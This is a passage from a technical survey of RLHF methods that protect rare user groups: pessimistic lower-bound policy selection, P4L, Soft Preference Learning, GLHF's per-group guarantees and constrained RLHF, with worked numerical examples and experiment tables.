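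Uneven data make this worse, because the estimates based on the fewest comparisons vary most and so are the most likely to rank highest. A rare group supplies few comparisons, and if a model tuned to the majority seldom gives the answers that group would like best, even fewer of those comparisons will include them.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) splits the resulting loss in two. If r is the true reward and r̂ the estimate, the learned policy π̂ falls short of any other policy π by at most

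[average of r − r̂ over π's answers] + [average of r̂ − r over π̂'s answers].

The first part is large when the estimate undervalues π's good answers. The second part is large when the estimate overvalues the learned policy's answers, and maximising the estimate increases this part.

### Using a lower bound

Pessimism means choosing the policy with the best lower confidence bound on its value. For a simple preference rate, the bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give in its two-sided form. In the one-sided form, if a fraction p̂ of n independent comparisons favour the new answer, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true rate is no lower than

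p̂ − √(log(1/δ) / (2n)).

Suppose 14 of 20 users in a group prefer a new answer to the default. The estimated preference rate is 0.70, but with δ at 0.05 the margin is 0.27, so the lower bound is 0.43. That is below one half, so the default stays. The same rate among 200 users would be enough to change the decision.

| Comparisons | Prefer the new answer | Estimate | Lower bound | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
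| 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.43 | Default |
| 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.51 | New answer |
| 200 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.61 | New answer |

For small groups, the choice of formula can decide the outcome. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, and an exact binomial calculation gives a bound of 0.49 for 14 out of 20. With 15 out of 20, a developer using the exact bound would choose the new answer, while one using Hoeffding's would still keep the default. If a developer tests ten new answers and wants all ten bounds to hold at once, Hoeffding's bound for 14 out of 20 falls to 0.34.

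These bounds allow only for chance, so they don't protect a group whose ratings are gameable.

### Pessimism for preference data

A reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work out a lower bound for this case. They assume that the reward is θ · φ(x, y), where φ lists known features of the answer and θ holds the weights to be learned. The developer fits θ̂ with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, then records which features the comparisons have tested:

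Σ = average of d dᵀ, where d = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂).

The pessimistic policy is the one that maximises

(m − v) · θ̂ − f · √[(m − v)ᵀ (Σ + cI)⁻¹ (m − v)].

Here m is the average feature vector of the policy's answers, v is a fixed reference point, and c is a small constant that keeps the inverse well defined. The first term is the estimated reward relative to v. The second is the penalty for uncertainty. Its multiplier f shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The result is the policy's value under the least favourable weights that are still plausible.

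In an example with the two features from the previous section, brevity and caution, a group has made 100 comparisons. The answers differed by 1 in brevity alone in 90 of them, and by 1 in caution alone in the other 10. The fitted weights are 0.8 for brevity and 1.2 for caution. The developer sets v at the default answer and f at 0.3, and has two candidates to replace the default.

| Candidate | Estimated gain over default | Penalty | Lower bound |
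|---|---|---|---|
| Briefer by 1, equally cautious | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| More cautious by 1, equally long | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.25 |

Maximising the estimate would select the more cautious answer. Pessimism selects the briefer one, because the group has tested brevity nine times as often.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, under this rule, the loss relative to the best policy is at most a constant times f times the same square root, calculated for the best policy. The comparisons therefore need to cover only the answers that the best policy would give. They don't have to cover bad answers, because a bad answer with little data gets a large penalty. The theorem also holds with any other policy in place of the best one, so the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well.

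Maximising the estimate has no such guarantee. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which it loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the developer collects, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks towards zero. A larger dataset doesn't help if the extra comparisons leave out the rarely compared answers, because an answer that people compared once and preferred that one time still gets a high estimate.

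The theory is much less useful for setting f. The formula contains an unspecified constant and a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. If the constant is 1, rewards run from −5 to 5, and there are 4,096 features, as in the last layer of InstructGPT's reward model, f falls below 1 only after more than 90 million comparisons. A developer would therefore have to set f by experiment, and the "95%" would no longer have the meaning it has in the theorem.

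Zhu and colleagues note that the formula may not work directly for a neural network, and suggest approximations. One is the KL penalty for straying from the original model, which their analysis helps to justify. But this is a crude form of pessimism, because the penalty is the same whether a group has supplied ten comparisons or ten thousand. Pessimism can also be applied without a reward score. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) subtracts a margin from the estimated probability that one answer beats another, which suits methods like Nash learning.

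### Why only the best policy needs coverage

Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, get a similar result without assuming that rewards are linear. They use records of which action a system took for each person and how well it turned out. Let Q(π) be a policy's true value, Q̂(π) its estimate and R(π) a margin of error that holds for every policy at once. Their method picks the policy π̂ with the highest Q̂(π) − R(π). If π* is the best policy, then

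Q(π̂) ≥ Q̂(π̂) − R(π̂) ≥ Q̂(π*) − R(π*) ≥ Q(π*) − 2R(π*).

The first and last steps use the margin of error, and the middle one holds because π̂ has the highest lower bound. The loss is therefore at most 2R(π*), which depends only on how well the data cover the best policy. If π̂ is instead chosen to maximise Q̂ alone, the limit is R(π*) + R(π̂). This π̂ could be any policy, so R(π̂) could be very large. Earlier work dealt with this by assuming "uniform overlap", meaning that the system had taken every action often enough with every kind of person.

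To estimate Q(π), Jin and colleagues weight each outcome by the inverse of the probability with which the system chose the action. If it chose an action 1% of the time, each outcome of that action counts 100 times. They assume the developer knows these probabilities. Language models assign a probability to each reply, but unless the reply is very short, that probability is so small that the weights would be useless. The method would better suit an assistant that picks one of a few answer styles.

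Jin and colleagues also allow for systems that keep learning and take unpromising actions less and less often. Their guarantee still holds as long as the system doesn't abandon the best actions too quickly. They prove that no method can do fundamentally better with the same data. Pessimism also did well in simulations and on 33 real-world datasets.

For a rare group, however, the best answer may be the one that tuning is making rarer. Suppose the assistant now uses the group's favourite style 1% of the time. In 500 rated conversations with the group, that style appears about five times. An estimate of how the group would rate an assistant that always used the style would depend on those few ratings, each counted 100 times, so its margin of error would be very large.

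### Pessimism when users differ

Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, combine Zhu and colleagues' penalty with known facts about each user, such as age. In their example, a model that learned from college students might talk about plasma and gravity when a preschooler asks what a star is. Their method calculates the lower bound for the people who will use the product rather than those who supplied the feedback.

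Like the low-rank methods in the previous section, Lee and colleagues' method assumes that a few factors explain most differences in taste. In their main simulation, this cuts the number of weights to learn from 580 to 138. All methods got worse as more of the comparisons involved the same two answers, but maximising the estimate always did worst. Lee and colleagues' method did best, and its advantage grew as the data became more uneven.

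The simulation included rare answers but not rare users. Another test, also with simulated users, used Personal-LLM, one of the datasets on which Zhao and colleagues tested PAFO. Neither test included an underrepresented group like the one in the preschool example.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) also covers newcomers who had not labelled anything before. Its method fits only the newcomer's own weights, as LoRe does, and then chooses pessimistically. The main algorithm's allowance for error has one part that shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows and another that shrinks only as each person supplies more, so a rare user still has to supply some comparisons.

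### P4L

All the policies so far make one choice at a time, but an assistant's reply can affect the rest of a conversation. Miao, Shahbaba and Qu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Individual Optimal Policy from Heterogeneous Data*, extend pessimism to sequences of decisions for people who respond differently. Their method is called Penalized Pessimistic Personalized Policy Learning, or P4L. It learns from existing records and works as follows:

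1. Give each individual i a hidden vector u_i that captures how that person differs from others. Nobody has to label these differences, because training infers the vectors from the records.
2. Learn one value function Q(s, a; u) for everybody. It predicts the total future reward from taking action a in situation s, with each later step discounted by a factor γ. The policy is also shared, so two people in the same situation get different treatment only if their vectors differ.
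3. Keep every value function that is consistent with the records. On average, a correct one makes the value now equal to the immediate reward plus γ times the value at the next step. If γ is 0.8, the reward is 0.5 and the next value is 2, the value now should be 2.1. P4L averages the discrepancies under many different weightings of the records and keeps the functions whose largest average is within a tolerance α.
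4. Score each candidate policy, together with the hidden vectors, by its total value under the least favourable function in that set.
5. Subtract μ · Σ_i (squared distance from u_i to the nearest of K centres), and choose the policy, vectors and centres with the best result. This penalty draws similar individuals together, so they get similar policies.

Sharing the value function makes coverage easier to achieve. One person's records needn't include every good action, as long as the subgroup's combined records do. If half of a subgroup's patients got one drug and half got another, P4L can compare the drugs for all of them.

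However, the pessimism applies to the total over all individuals. A discrepancy of 1 that occurs only in a group making up 1% of the data adds 0.01 to the average, so value functions that are badly wrong about this group can stay in the set. The least favourable function for the population may therefore be too optimistic about the group. Miao and colleagues' guarantee for a group also weakens as its share of the data falls.

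#### Balancing a pole

The first test used simulated individuals with three different patterns of movement. The second used CartPole, a standard task in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 300 steps. Miao and colleagues mixed records of 100 runs from each of three versions of the task, which had different poles and pushing forces. The table shows the average number of steps before the pole fell when both the pole and the force varied.

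| Method | Short pole, weak push | Medium pole, medium push | Long pole, strong push |
|---|---|---|---|
| P4L with 3 centres | 236.4 | 192.0 | 203.8 |
| P4L, number of centres estimated from data | 181.2 | 146.8 | 199.2 |
| P4L with 4 centres | 165.3 | 127.5 | 179.6 |
| Separate policies after clustering | 165.4 | 132.1 | 193.2 |
| One policy for all versions | 154.4 | 132.2 | 164.9 |

P4L clearly did best when the researchers gave it the correct number of centres. With four centres it did slightly worse than clustering in all three versions. When it estimated the number from the data, it still beat the alternatives, but by much less. A developer doesn't know how many kinds of user there are, so the estimated version is the fairest guide.

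Each version supplied a third of the data, so the test provides little evidence about rare individuals. It also doesn't isolate the benefit of caution, because the rival methods lack P4L's pessimism and they share data differently.

#### Treating sepsis

The third test used intensive care records from a Boston hospital for patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. After cleaning, the data covered 16,356 patients. Every four hours, a policy chose among three levels of intravenous fluid and three levels of a drug that raises blood pressure. The reward was the negative of a standard organ failure score, so values closer to zero are better.

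| Policy | Estimated value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| P4L | −5.40 | 2.10 |
| Clinicians' decisions | −6.13 | 1.82 |
| Separate policies after clustering | −6.54 | 2.31 |
| One policy for all (fitted Q-iteration) | −7.09 | 2.65 |
| One policy for all (V-learning) | −7.32 | 2.55 |

P4L's lead over the clinicians is 0.73, far smaller than either standard error. No patient received treatment under the learned policy. Miao and colleagues estimated all the values with a simulator they trained on the same hospital records. The simulator is likely to be least reliable for treatments that doctors seldom chose and for patients unlike the rest. The result is a reason to study the method further, but it doesn't establish that P4L would treat patients better than doctors do. The researchers don't report separate results for rare types of patient.

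#### What would change with an assistant

Miao and colleagues didn't test P4L on language models, and an assistant would break several of its assumptions. P4L chooses from a short list of actions, two in CartPole and nine for sepsis, while an assistant can write any number of different replies. P4L also receives a reward after every action, on the same scale for every patient. An assistant gets few ratings, and comparisons between answers have no common scale.

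The theory assumes that members of a subgroup respond identically and that each person responds in the same way throughout, but a user's needs can change within a week, especially during a mental health crisis. It also assumes that every subgroup's share stays above some fixed minimum as the data grow, which excludes the rarest groups. For someone who isn't in the records, Miao and colleagues suggest collecting more data, assigning the person to a subgroup and using that subgroup's policy. They leave this to future work, although an assistant would need to be most cautious with new users about whom it has little data.

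### When caution protects the majority's answer

Caution prevents bad changes but also delays good ones. The table compares two rules for replacing a default answer. The first switches if more than half of the comparisons favour the new answer, and the second if Hoeffding's lower bound exceeds one half.

| True rate at which the group prefers the new answer | Chance of switching on the estimate, 20 comparisons | Chance of switching on the lower bound, 20 comparisons | Chance of switching on the lower bound, 200 comparisons |
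|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 25% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |
| 70% | 95% | 24% | Almost 100% |

With 20 comparisons, the cautious rule almost never makes the group worse off. But when 70% of the group would prefer the new answer, the rule keeps the worse default three times out of four. Larger groups supply enough comparisons sooner. If a product collects 4,000 comparisons a week, a group with 90% of the users supplies the 38 needed when 70% prefer the new answer in under two hours. A group with 0.5% of the users takes about two weeks, and one with 0.05% takes over four months.

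That delay is tolerable if the default is reasonably good for everyone. But if the default is just what the majority likes, choosing cautiously continues the harm to rare groups that the developer set out to fix.

The calculation also favours the default by testing the new answer against one half, as if how the group rates the default were certain. But the same 20 comparisons give the default an estimate of 0.30 and a lower bound of 0.03. If the developer compared the two lower bounds, the new answer would win by 0.43 to 0.03.

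In Zhu and colleagues' formula, the reference point v determines this choice. If v is set at the default, the default scores zero with no penalty, and an alternative wins only if its estimated advantage exceeds its uncertainty penalty. If v is halfway between the two answers, both get the same penalty and the one with the higher estimate wins. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v at the most common feature vector in the data. This is sensible for coverage, but in pooled data the most common answer probably reflects the majority's tastes.

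A developer should therefore favor the default only for a reason that applies to the group concerned, such as a good safety record with its members or a large difference in harm between the two possible mistakes. For example, wrongly dropping a warning about drug interactions can do far more damage than wrongly keeping it. For tone or length, a mistake in either direction does about the same harm, so there is little reason to require extra evidence before departing from the default for a minority.

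#### A reference model that already leans one way

The KL penalty builds a similar advantage into training. The tuned model's odds of giving A over B are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp((r_A − r_B) / λ), by the formula in the first section. Suppose 60% of people prefer B, r_A − r_B equals the log-odds of preferring A, and λ is 1. If the reference model gives A 99 times as often as B, the tuned odds are 99 × (40/60) = 66 to 1, so the assistant gives A 98.5% of the time although most people prefer B.

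*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case, in which the model discards minority opinions altogether, "preference collapse". It shows that replacing the KL penalty with other measures from the same family, known as f-divergences, doesn't prevent this. Removing the penalty doesn't help either. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that the policy would then always give the single highest-scoring answer, which also ignores the minority.

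*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) traces the problem to the KL penalty doing two jobs at once. It keeps the model close to the reference model, and it keeps the model's answers varied. The paper's method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each job its own strength. If a is the pull towards the reference model and b is the reward for variety, the best policy is proportional to

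π_ref(y | x)^(a/b) · exp(r(x, y) / b).

Setting a and b both to λ gives the ordinary formula. If b stays at 1 and a falls to 0.5, the reference model's odds of 99 to 1 count as only about 10 to 1, and the assistant gives A 87% of the time instead of 98.5%. With a at zero, it gives A 40% of the time, matching the population. But the pull towards the reference model also keeps the assistant away from odd answers that the reward model overrates, so a developer can't safely set a to zero. Matching the population also gives each person a 40% chance of getting A, whichever answer they prefer.

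#### Separate reference models

Another option is to give each group its own reference model, so that a cautious model stays close to a default that suits people like the user. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) tested this on 1,300 emotional support conversations between people. Those seeking help had regularly rated their supporter's messages from 1 to 5. The model predicted whether a rating would be high (4 or 5) or low, and didn't write replies.

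Fu and colleagues clustered the users much as MaxMin-RLHF does. They assigned each user to whichever of two copies of a tuned model gave that user's conversations a higher probability. After ten rounds of assignment and retraining, one copy served as the reference model for the majority and the other for the minority. During reinforcement learning, the KL penalty pulled the model towards whichever reference model better fitted the conversation.

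With clustering alone, the plain version of the model's weighted F1, a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.28 to 0.61 for minority users and from 0.84 to 0.89 for the majority. The minority's gain may come simply from recognising these users and predicting more low ratings for them, because the researchers defined the minority as users who gave high ratings no more than 60% of the time. Consistent with this explanation, in one version the score for predicting the minority's high ratings fell from 0.49 to 0.18, and the score for predicting the majority's low ratings fell from 0.21 to zero. The researchers also chose the best round using the same data on which they reported these results.

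Reinforcement learning was a more direct test of the separate reference models, and the results were mixed. The table gives macro F1, an average that counts high and low ratings equally.

| Starting model | One reference model | Separate reference models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Prompted to reason about the user | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Trained on written reasoning about the user | 0.61 | 0.59 |

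These figures combine all users, so they don't establish that the minority benefited from having its own reference model. Fu and colleagues attribute the loss in the last row to poor synthetic reasoning and acknowledge that the clustered models predicted some minority subgroups badly.

Separate defaults for different groups still seem worth testing in an assistant that writes its own replies. The groups would have to be based on what people want, not on how often they are satisfied. Each user would also have to be placed in the right group, which is hardest when there is little data on them. If a user is placed in the wrong group, a cautious assistant will keep its answers close to the wrong default.

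### Asking the user or gathering data

Pessimism is designed for learners that can't collect more evidence. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) contrasts it with the usual approach for systems that learn as they go, which is to try actions with a high upper confidence bound. Trying an uncertain action either finds an improvement or teaches the system to avoid that action. An assistant is somewhere between these two kinds of learner, because it has to answer now but can usually ask a question first.

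Developers can also use Zhu and colleagues' formula to choose what to ask. The most informative comparison is between two answers whose difference d has the largest dᵀ(Σ + cI)⁻¹d, which is the difference that past comparisons have tested least. In the brevity and caution example, this value is about 1.1 for a difference in brevity and 10 for an equal difference in caution. The developer should therefore ask about caution, even though the pessimistic policy avoids relying on it.

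One person's preference can be easier to establish than a group's average. If someone picks the cautious answer five times in a row, an exact 95% bound rules out indifference. One direct question may be enough to learn whether the user wants caveats. But people get tired of questions, and they may not know what they want until they see it.

The kind of feedback matters too. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) compares pessimistic learning from comparisons with pessimistic learning from numerical ratings. Learning from ratings may need data with stronger coverage, because people use scales inconsistently and can exaggerate differences. The advantage of comparisons depends on people's choices following the Bradley–Terry model without bias, so the result is weaker evidence for real users than for the theorem's idealised ones.

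Developers can also gather data by occasionally varying the assistant's answers. Jiang and Xie note that systems that make one-step choices often include a little random exploration so that their records are useful later. This produces little data on a rare group. If the group has 1,000 conversations a month and 2% of them include a new style, the group sees that style 20 times a month. If users rate one message in a thousand, as with the hearts on Meta's chatbot, the developer might wait years for a single rating.

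A paid panel can supply 200 comparisons from the group much faster. Its members know they are taking part in a test, and the developer can screen the answers before showing them. Exploration on ordinary users exposes them to whatever the system tries, and Jiang and Xie give this as a reason for learning from existing records when people are involved. A developer can reduce this risk by varying only tone, length and level of detail, and keeping safety advice unchanged.

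## Bounding the harm to a group

Better data and a better training objective make harm to a rare group less likely, but they don't limit how bad it could be. That requires a bound, a proved limit on how much the group can lose. Most theorems about learning from feedback bound only the average loss over all users, which can allow a rare group to lose almost everything.

### From an average to a group

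Average regret is the sum of the groups' regrets, weighted by their shares:

R = p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + … + p_K R_K.

If no group's regret is negative, no term can exceed the total. So p_k R_k is at most R, and

R_k ≤ R / p_k.

Even a low average regret, such as 0.01 on a utility scale from 0 to 1, allows a regret of up to 0.02 for a group with half of all users and up to 1.0, the whole scale, for a group with 1% of users. Every member of the smaller group could get the worst possible answer every time while everyone else got the best. To limit that group's regret to 0.1, the developer would have to prove that the average regret is at most 0.001.

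A group's regret can't be negative when it is measured against the group's own best policy. Some theorems instead measure regret against the single policy that is best on average across all users. A group can do better than that policy, so its regret can be negative and cancel out another group's losses in the average. If 99% of users gain 0.01 relative to that policy and the other 1% lose 0.9, average regret is slightly below zero.

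Miao and colleagues use the conversion to bound group regret for P4L, their pessimistic method for sequences of decisions. With N individuals and T records each, average regret shrinks at a rate close to 1/√(NT). Dividing by p_k gives group k a rate close to 1/√(N p_k² T). If the developer knew the groups and learned from group k's records alone, the rate would be close to 1/√(N p_k T), which is √p_k times the previous rate. The table shows both group rates for a million records, leaving out constants and logarithms.

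| Group share | Rate derived from the average | Rate from the group's own records |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.03 |

Miao and colleagues acknowledge that larger groups could overwhelm small ones, because P4L's objective is average regret. They don't prove that the bound is tight, so P4L may serve rare groups better than the table suggests.

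The bound also relies on P4L's assumption that no group's share approaches zero, because the proof treats a term that depends on the smallest share as a constant. The theorem shows that a good solution exists but doesn't guarantee that the training procedure will find it.

### A guarantee for every named group

Brodkey and colleagues propose Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), a method that bounds each group's result directly. The setting is one prompt with m candidate answers. The developer names K groups in advance, which may overlap, and knows which of them each user belongs to. T users, drawn at random from the population, make one comparison each. For each combination of memberships, the algorithm learns a lottery, which is a set of probabilities for the m answers. Every lottery must stay within a KL distance τ of the reference model.

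If the groups didn't overlap, the developer could simply run Nash learning separately in each. With overlap, someone in three groups would have three lotteries but can receive only one. GLHF keeps a lottery and a weight for every group and works through the users one at a time:

1. Take the weighted average of the lotteries of the user's groups. This is the current policy for that user.
2. Draw one answer from this policy and another at random from the rest, and ask the user to choose.
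3. Score the two answers. If the policy gives the winner with probability a and the loser with probability b, the winner scores b / (a + b) and the loser −a / (a + b). With a at 20% and b at 60%, the scores are +0.75 and −0.25, so an unexpected win counts for more.
4. In each of the user's groups, shift the lottery towards the winner and away from the loser, and pull it back if it has gone beyond τ. Raise the group's weight if its lottery had a positive average score, and lower it if the score was negative.
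5. After the last user, serve the average of all the policies held along the way.

Each group's updates get smaller as its comparisons accumulate. The algorithm doesn't need to know the group shares or β.

The main theorem limits how badly any rival could beat the learned policy. Suppose members of group k choose between an answer from the policy and one from some fixed rival lottery. The rival's margin is the fraction of choices it wins minus the fraction it loses. With probability at least 1 − δ, no permitted rival has a margin above ε_k in any of the named groups, where

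ε_k = 8 · √(C · H / (T p_k)) + 8 · C · H / (T p_k),

H = τ + log(2K / δ) + log[K · (1 + ½ log(T + 1))].

If the last term of H is less than 1, it counts as 1. C is m − 1 if the algorithm picks pairs as in step 2, which Brodkey and colleagues call active sampling, and m(m − 1)/2 if it picks them at random. With 100 candidate answers, C is 99 under active sampling and 4,950 under random sampling.

T p_k is the number of group members the developer can expect among the T users. The error therefore shrinks with the square root of that number, a rate P4L would reach only if it were given the groups. The error bound depends on the number of groups only through logarithms, so naming more groups raises the bound only slightly.

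To get from margins to utility, Brodkey and colleagues take the inequality behind Nash learning's distortion limit and apply it within each group. Write W_k for the group's average utility under GLHF, and W*_k for its average under the best permitted fixed lottery. That lottery is one of the rivals, so its margin over GLHF is at most ε_k. The inequality then gives

−ε_k ≤ 2β · (W_k / 4 − ℓ · W*_k), with ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2) / β,

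which rearranges to

W_k ≥ 4ℓ · W*_k − 2ε_k / β.

The limit on margins holds however people choose. The step to utility requires everyone to follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same β.

### What a million users guarantee

For a prompt with four answers, ten groups, a million users and active sampling, C is 3 and H is about 10.9 when τ is 0.5 and δ is 0.05. The table assumes that each group's best permitted lottery is worth 0.8 to its members.

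| Group share | Expected members | Error ε_k | Guaranteed utility, β = 1 | Guaranteed utility, β = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 0.065 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.48 | None | 0.13 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | Over 1 | None | None |

When β = 1, the guarantee for the 1% group is 0.92 · W*_k − 0.97. This is negative even if the group's best lottery is worth 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing, even though 10,000 of the group's members took part. For the 0.1% group, even the limit on margins rules nothing out, because the limit is at least 1 and no margin can exceed 1.

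An untuned model can have a better guarantee than a tuned one. Suppose the reference model gives all four answers equally often. No permitted lottery can then give any answer more than about 73% of the time, or 2.9 times as often as the reference model does. The reference model so already provides every group with at least 34% of its best permitted utility, or 0.28 in this example. When β is 4.6, that is about what the theorem guarantees the 10% group after a million comparisons, and twice what it guarantees the 1% group.

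These are worst-case figures, and GLHF would probably do much better in practice. But to prove that the error for the 1% group is at most 0.065, the developer would need about 500,000 members of that group, or 50 million users drawn at random. By contrast, increasing the number of groups from ten to 1,000 raises the error for the largest group only from 0.065 to 0.089.

Recruiting extra members of the rare group costs less than enlarging the whole sample, because the error depends on the number of group members. The theorem then applies to the recruited mix of users. If the developer recruits extra Welsh speakers, for example, they will also be overrepresented among the pensioners in the data, and the guarantee for pensioners will apply to that skewed mix.

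*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proposes a way to choose whose preferences to collect. Its optimality guarantee applies only to an estimate of how useful the collected data will be, so the policy trained on those data may not be the one that serves users best.

### Why some loss remains

With unlimited data, ε_k disappears and each group's distortion is at most 1/(4ℓ), the same bound that Gölz and colleagues derived for whole populations. This bound is 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.34 when β is 4.6. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a better factor for any group. They reuse the population that Gölz and colleagues constructed, in which one answer is far better on average but every comparison splits evenly.

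For example, with β at 4.6, 18.7% of a group's members could value the special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The group's average utility is then 0.187 for the special answer and 0.081 for each of the others. The comparisons look the same whichever answer is special, so an algorithm can't use them to identify it. With 100 answers, any algorithm must give at least one of them no more than 1% of the time. If that answer is the special one, the group gets about 44% of the highest average utility it could have had.

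Adding more users or choosing pairs more cleverly doesn't help. Group labels don't help either if membership is unrelated to preferences, because giving different members different lotteries has the same average result as giving them all one lottery.

The proof depends on each user making only one comparison. As in the earlier worked case, repeated choices by the same people would reveal the disagreement, so a developer who can collect more comparisons from the same users can avoid this limit.

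Groups whose members agree also get a much better guarantee. Let D_k be the average utility that members would get from their own favourite answers, minus W*_k. Brodkey and colleagues prove that

W_k ≥ W*_k − ε_k / (2βℓ) − (1/(4ℓ) − 1) · D_k.

Suppose β is 4.6, W*_k is 0.8, D_k is 0.05 and data are plentiful. The group is then guaranteed about 0.73, compared with 0.34 under the general bound. If all members share a favourite answer and the KL limit allows the assistant to give it every time, D_k is zero and the bound on the group's loss shrinks to zero as data grow. A group defined by what its members want therefore has a stronger guarantee than a demographic group whose members disagree. But if the reference model seldom gives the favourite answer, the KL limit can keep D_k large even when everyone agrees.

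A guarantee for every group doesn't necessarily cover the whole population. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with three equally large sets of users, all of whom value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0. One group contains the first and second sets, and another contains the second and third. A policy that gives A only to the second set gives each group half of its best possible utility, a distortion of 2. Across the whole population, the distortion is 3, and two-thirds of users get nothing. Adding "everyone" to the list of groups bounds the distortion for the population, but some members of a well-served group may still get nothing.

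### Tests on coffee and on the colour of the sky

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They generated one comparison per person from the ratings, trained on the comparisons, and measured utility with the ratings of people left out of training. The groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with little coffee expertise, parents and people who work from home. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?"

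The table shows the distortion for whichever group did worst.

| Policy | Coffee | Sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, one lottery for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| GLHF without group labels | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Untrained, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee comparisons, the untrained policy served the worst-off group better than either method that trained one lottery for everyone. Both methods raised average utility, and Nash learning's distortion for the whole population was only 1.005, but they left several groups worse off than no training did. Although the comparisons were simulated, they used real people's tastes, so they are better evidence of harm from pooling than tests with invented users.

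Letting the policy move further from the reference made Nash learning worse for older people, women and people with little expertise, whereas GLHF's worst-group distortion fell from 1.11 to 1.07 over the same range.

In the sky test, two of the six answers were factually wrong, so the untrained policy gave a wrong answer a third of the time. Every group was better off without those answers, and training one lottery for everyone helped even the worst-off group.

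Neither test included a rare group. The smallest coffee group had 483 people, or 14% of the sample, and each subgroup in the sky test had about half the personas' ratings. The researchers also picked some groups because their preferences differed from the average, which favours a method that uses group labels. None of the competing methods had those labels. The tests therefore support using labels but don't show that GLHF is the best way to use them.

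The experiments don't test the theorem either. In the main runs, simulated users always chose the option they had rated higher, which corresponds to an infinite β, where the theorem guarantees nothing. With β at 4, GLHF still did better, at 1.09 against 1.27 on coffee and 1.06 against 1.32 on the sky. But the samples were still so small that, for coffee drinkers aged 45 or over, the formula gives an error above 2, although no margin can exceed 1. With β at 1 or below and randomly chosen pairs, GLHF did slightly worse than the untrained policy on coffee.

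### A floor for one group

A developer can set a minimum average reward for one group instead of bounding every group's distance from its own best result. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) maximise the average reward of a target population, minus the usual KL penalty, while keeping a protected group's average reward above a floor. The best policy has the same form as in worst-group training, and follows the target population's reward plus a weight w times the protected group's reward. If the policy with w at zero already meets the floor, w stays at zero. Otherwise the algorithm searches for the w that meets it.

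The rewards are only estimates, so Latham and Moharrami offer a conservative version that subtracts a margin for uncertainty, much as Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method does. This version certifies with high probability that the floor is met. To check whether a floor is achievable, the developer can look at the policy that always gives the protected group's highest-scoring answer. If the lower bound on that policy's value is above the floor, some policy can meet it.

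An absolute floor on a group's utility, such as 0.6, has the same problem as worst-group training, because comparisons don't reveal a group's utility level. Latham and Moharrami point out that a floor relative to what the reference model provides avoids this problem, though they analyse the absolute floor. Naming the group in advance also removes the need for the comparisons that worst-group training uses to identify which group is worst off, a requirement shown in Mukherjee and colleagues' analysis.

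Latham and Moharrami's guarantee covers many prompts rather than just one, as in GLHF. But it holds only on average over a fixed distribution of prompts, and they state that it is "not a per-prompt, per-response, or distribution-shift guarantee". A protected group could get excellent recipes and poor medical advice and still be above its floor. They also have both populations judge every pair of answers, so a rare group would have to supply as many judgements as the other population.

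### How many people an update made worse off

A group's average can rise while many of its members become worse off. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) studies the fraction negatively affected, which is the share of people who do worse under a change than they would have done without it.

Suppose a developer randomly assigns users to the old or new version of an assistant and records whether it solved their problem. The old version helps 80% of its users and the new one 82%. At best, the new version helps everyone the old one would have helped, plus another 2%, and harms nobody. At worst, all of the 18% whom the new version fails are people the old one would have helped. If the old version helps a fraction a and the new one a fraction b, then

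max(0, a − b) ≤ fraction harmed ≤ min(a, 1 − b).

So between 0% and 18% of users may have been better off before the update. Kallus proves that more data of this kind cannot narrow the range, because no user's outcome is visible under both versions.

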